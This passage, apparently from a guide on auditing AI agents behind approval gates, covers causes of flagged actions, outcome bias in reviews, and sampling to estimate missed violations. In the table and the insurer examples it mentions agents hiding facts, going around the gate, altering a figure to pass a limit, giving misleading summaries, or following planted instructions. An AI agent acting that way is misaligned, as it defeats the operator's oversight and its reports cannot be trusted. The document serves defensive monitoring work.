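| A new fact arrived after the approval | Acted within its authority | Correct on the facts it had | No sign of a problem | Undo or correct the effect if necessary |
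| The organisation changed the rule | Acted within its authority | Correct at the time | Changed on purpose | Dismiss the flag, unless the new rule covers past actions |
| The gate used a figure that the file contradicted | At fault only if it supplied the figure | Needs to check the source | No sign of a problem | Undo the effect if necessary and repair the gate |
| The gate failed to apply a rule in force | May have relied on the gate | Faulty | No sign of a problem | Undo the effect if necessary and repair the gate |
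| The agent hid a fact or went around the gate | Unsafe with its current access | Open to evasion | May be sound | Withdraw access, undo the effect and repair the gate |
| Two careful judges read the rule differently | Followed a reasonable reading | Followed a reasonable reading | Ambiguous | Change the rule to settle the question |
| The reviewer made a mistake | No evidence of a problem | No evidence of a problem | No evidence of a problem | Dismiss the flag and correct the reviewer |

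One action can have several causes. In the commercial property case, the agent's summary was misleading, and the underwriter who relied on it lacked the authority to approve the policy. The insurer would need to fix the authority check and find out whether the agent's summaries are often misleading. It could reasonably withdraw the agent's access in the meantime, because the next summary might also be misleading, whether or not the agent meant it to be.

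An operator needs more evidence to withdraw an agent's access permanently than to pause it. At a precision of 9%, a single unconfirmed flag is poor evidence against an agent. The case is much stronger if a person has confirmed that the agent changed a figure to get past the limit, even if it did so only once.

### Intent, harm and hindsight

An operator cannot tell from a flag alone what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes too far while trying to help, it misunderstands what the action will affect, someone has planted instructions in something it reads, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" of code, and it tries to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. A reviewer could refuse that deletion whichever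 of the four reasons explained it. To find out which one did, an investigator would have to look at what the agent had read and whether it had tried to conceal the deletion or get around an earlier refusal.

A flag also doesn't prove that the action caused harm. If the insurer paid 4,800 dollars on a loss that turned out to be 7,200 dollars, it may not have overpaid. A senior reviewer might approve the payment and send the customer the remaining 2,400 dollars.

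The decision may also have been right when the gate made it, but people who know that something turned out badly find this hard to judge. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in students who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a physician who decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision at 1.81 on average if they had read that the operation succeeded, and 0.45 if they had read that it failed. The bias also appeared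 in people who said that outcomes should not count.

Knowing the outcome can also sway how professionals judge a decision. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions in written cases that differed only in the final sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

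Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested something closer to an incident review. They gave 212 people accounts of hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation, and varied only the patient's outcome. Ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. This is a small change, but people also chose punitive recommendations more often after a death. Among the 41 patient safety experts, the number choosing them rose from 6 to 10. Across the whole study, experts showed less outcome bias than other participants, but they still showed some.

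Hindsight bias is the related tendency to believe afterwards that an outcome was more predictable than it was. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on it, and says safety experts often see it as an obstacle to learning from accidents. Someone who knows about the 7,200-dollar estimate may look at the original photographs of the house and feel that the damage was obvious. It is better to ask what, if anything, in the file on the day of the approval pointed to a higher loss.

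An operator can reduce both biases by giving human reviewers only the facts and rules from the time of the decision, and revealing later events only after they give a verdict. This matches the first of the four replays. The experiments tested people, so they don't show whether models have the same biases, but a model can also review the old record first.

A bad outcome is still a good reason to investigate, because an investigator may find evidence that the gate missed. An effect can also need repair when nobody was at fault, as with the one that needed compensation in the scripted test by Bhadane and colleagues. If an insurer learns of fraud an hour after making a payment, it will want the money back even if every check was sound. An operator can decide whether to repair an effect by looking at the current situation, but blame depends on the information available to the agent or the gate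 at the time of the action.

### Too few flags, or suddenly many

An operator should be suspicious if a reviewer never flags anything. A reviewer with a false positive rate of 0.4% should raise about 400 false alarms in 100,000 acceptable actions. If it raises none, it may be switched off, reading the wrong log or repeating the gate's decisions.

Even a reviewer that works won't flag actions missing from its record. A rule engine also applies only the rules that somebody wrote down, a limit that Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge in their own system. If everyone at the insurer knows not to pay a claim while the customer is in hospital and can't confirm the details, but nobody has added that rule, the engine will pass every such payment.

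Other violations do not appear in any single agent's record. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers and traders from sharing confidential information. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help with a task. Neither step breaks a rule on its own, but the exchange can combine restricted information with related information from the trading side. A reviewer that looks at each agent separately could pass both records.

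A rise in flags can be just as misleading if the rules have changed. Suppose an insurer cuts its limit from 5,000 to 4,000 dollars on 1 June, and flags rise from 12 in May to 95 in June. The operator can review both months under both limits:

| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on May's claims | 12 | 92 |
| Flags on June's claims | 13 | 95 |

June looks much like May under either limit, so the new rule accounts for nearly all of the rise. An organisation that replaces its reviewer should likewise run the old and new reviewers on the same month of records before concluding that its agents have become better or worse.

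### Checking the actions that nobody flagged

To estimate how many violations the reviewer misses, people have to check a random sample of the actions it did not flag. Take the example with 813 flags among 100,000 actions, and suppose people check every flag and confirm 415. They then check 5,000 of the remaining 99,187 actions, chosen at random, and find 4 that are unacceptable. The estimated number of misses is

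4 / 5,000 × 99,187 ≈ 79

The reviewer flagged 415 actions that were confirmed as unacceptable and missed an estimated 79 others, or 16% of the total of about 494. The estimate of missed actions is based on only 4 cases in the sample, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 203, which corresponds to a false negative rate of 5% to 33%.

If the reviewer had missed 85 actions, a smaller sample of 1,000 would have a 42% chance of containing none of them. Finding none in a sample of that size would still be compatible with about 300 misses. The operator can use people's time better by sampling more heavily where mistakes do more harm, for example one payment in 10 but only one file edit in 100. Each bad payment in the sample then counts as 10 bad payments, and each bad edit counts as 100 bad edits.

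Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that judges share. An operator could do the same with cases that people have labelled, by running them through the gate and several possible reviewers. The best reviewer is the one that catches the most actions the gate wrongly allowed without raising too many false alarms, even if another model has higher overall accuracy.

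Human checkers will miss some violations too, especially if they read thousands of harmless actions to find four bad ones. Giving them a mix of flagged and unflagged actions, unlabelled, keeps them from relying on the reviewer's verdict. The operator can also plant known violations in the sample. If the checkers find 16 of 20 planted cases, they are missing about 20%, and the estimate of 79 misses should rise to about 99. This correction works only if the planted cases are as hard to recognise as the real ones.
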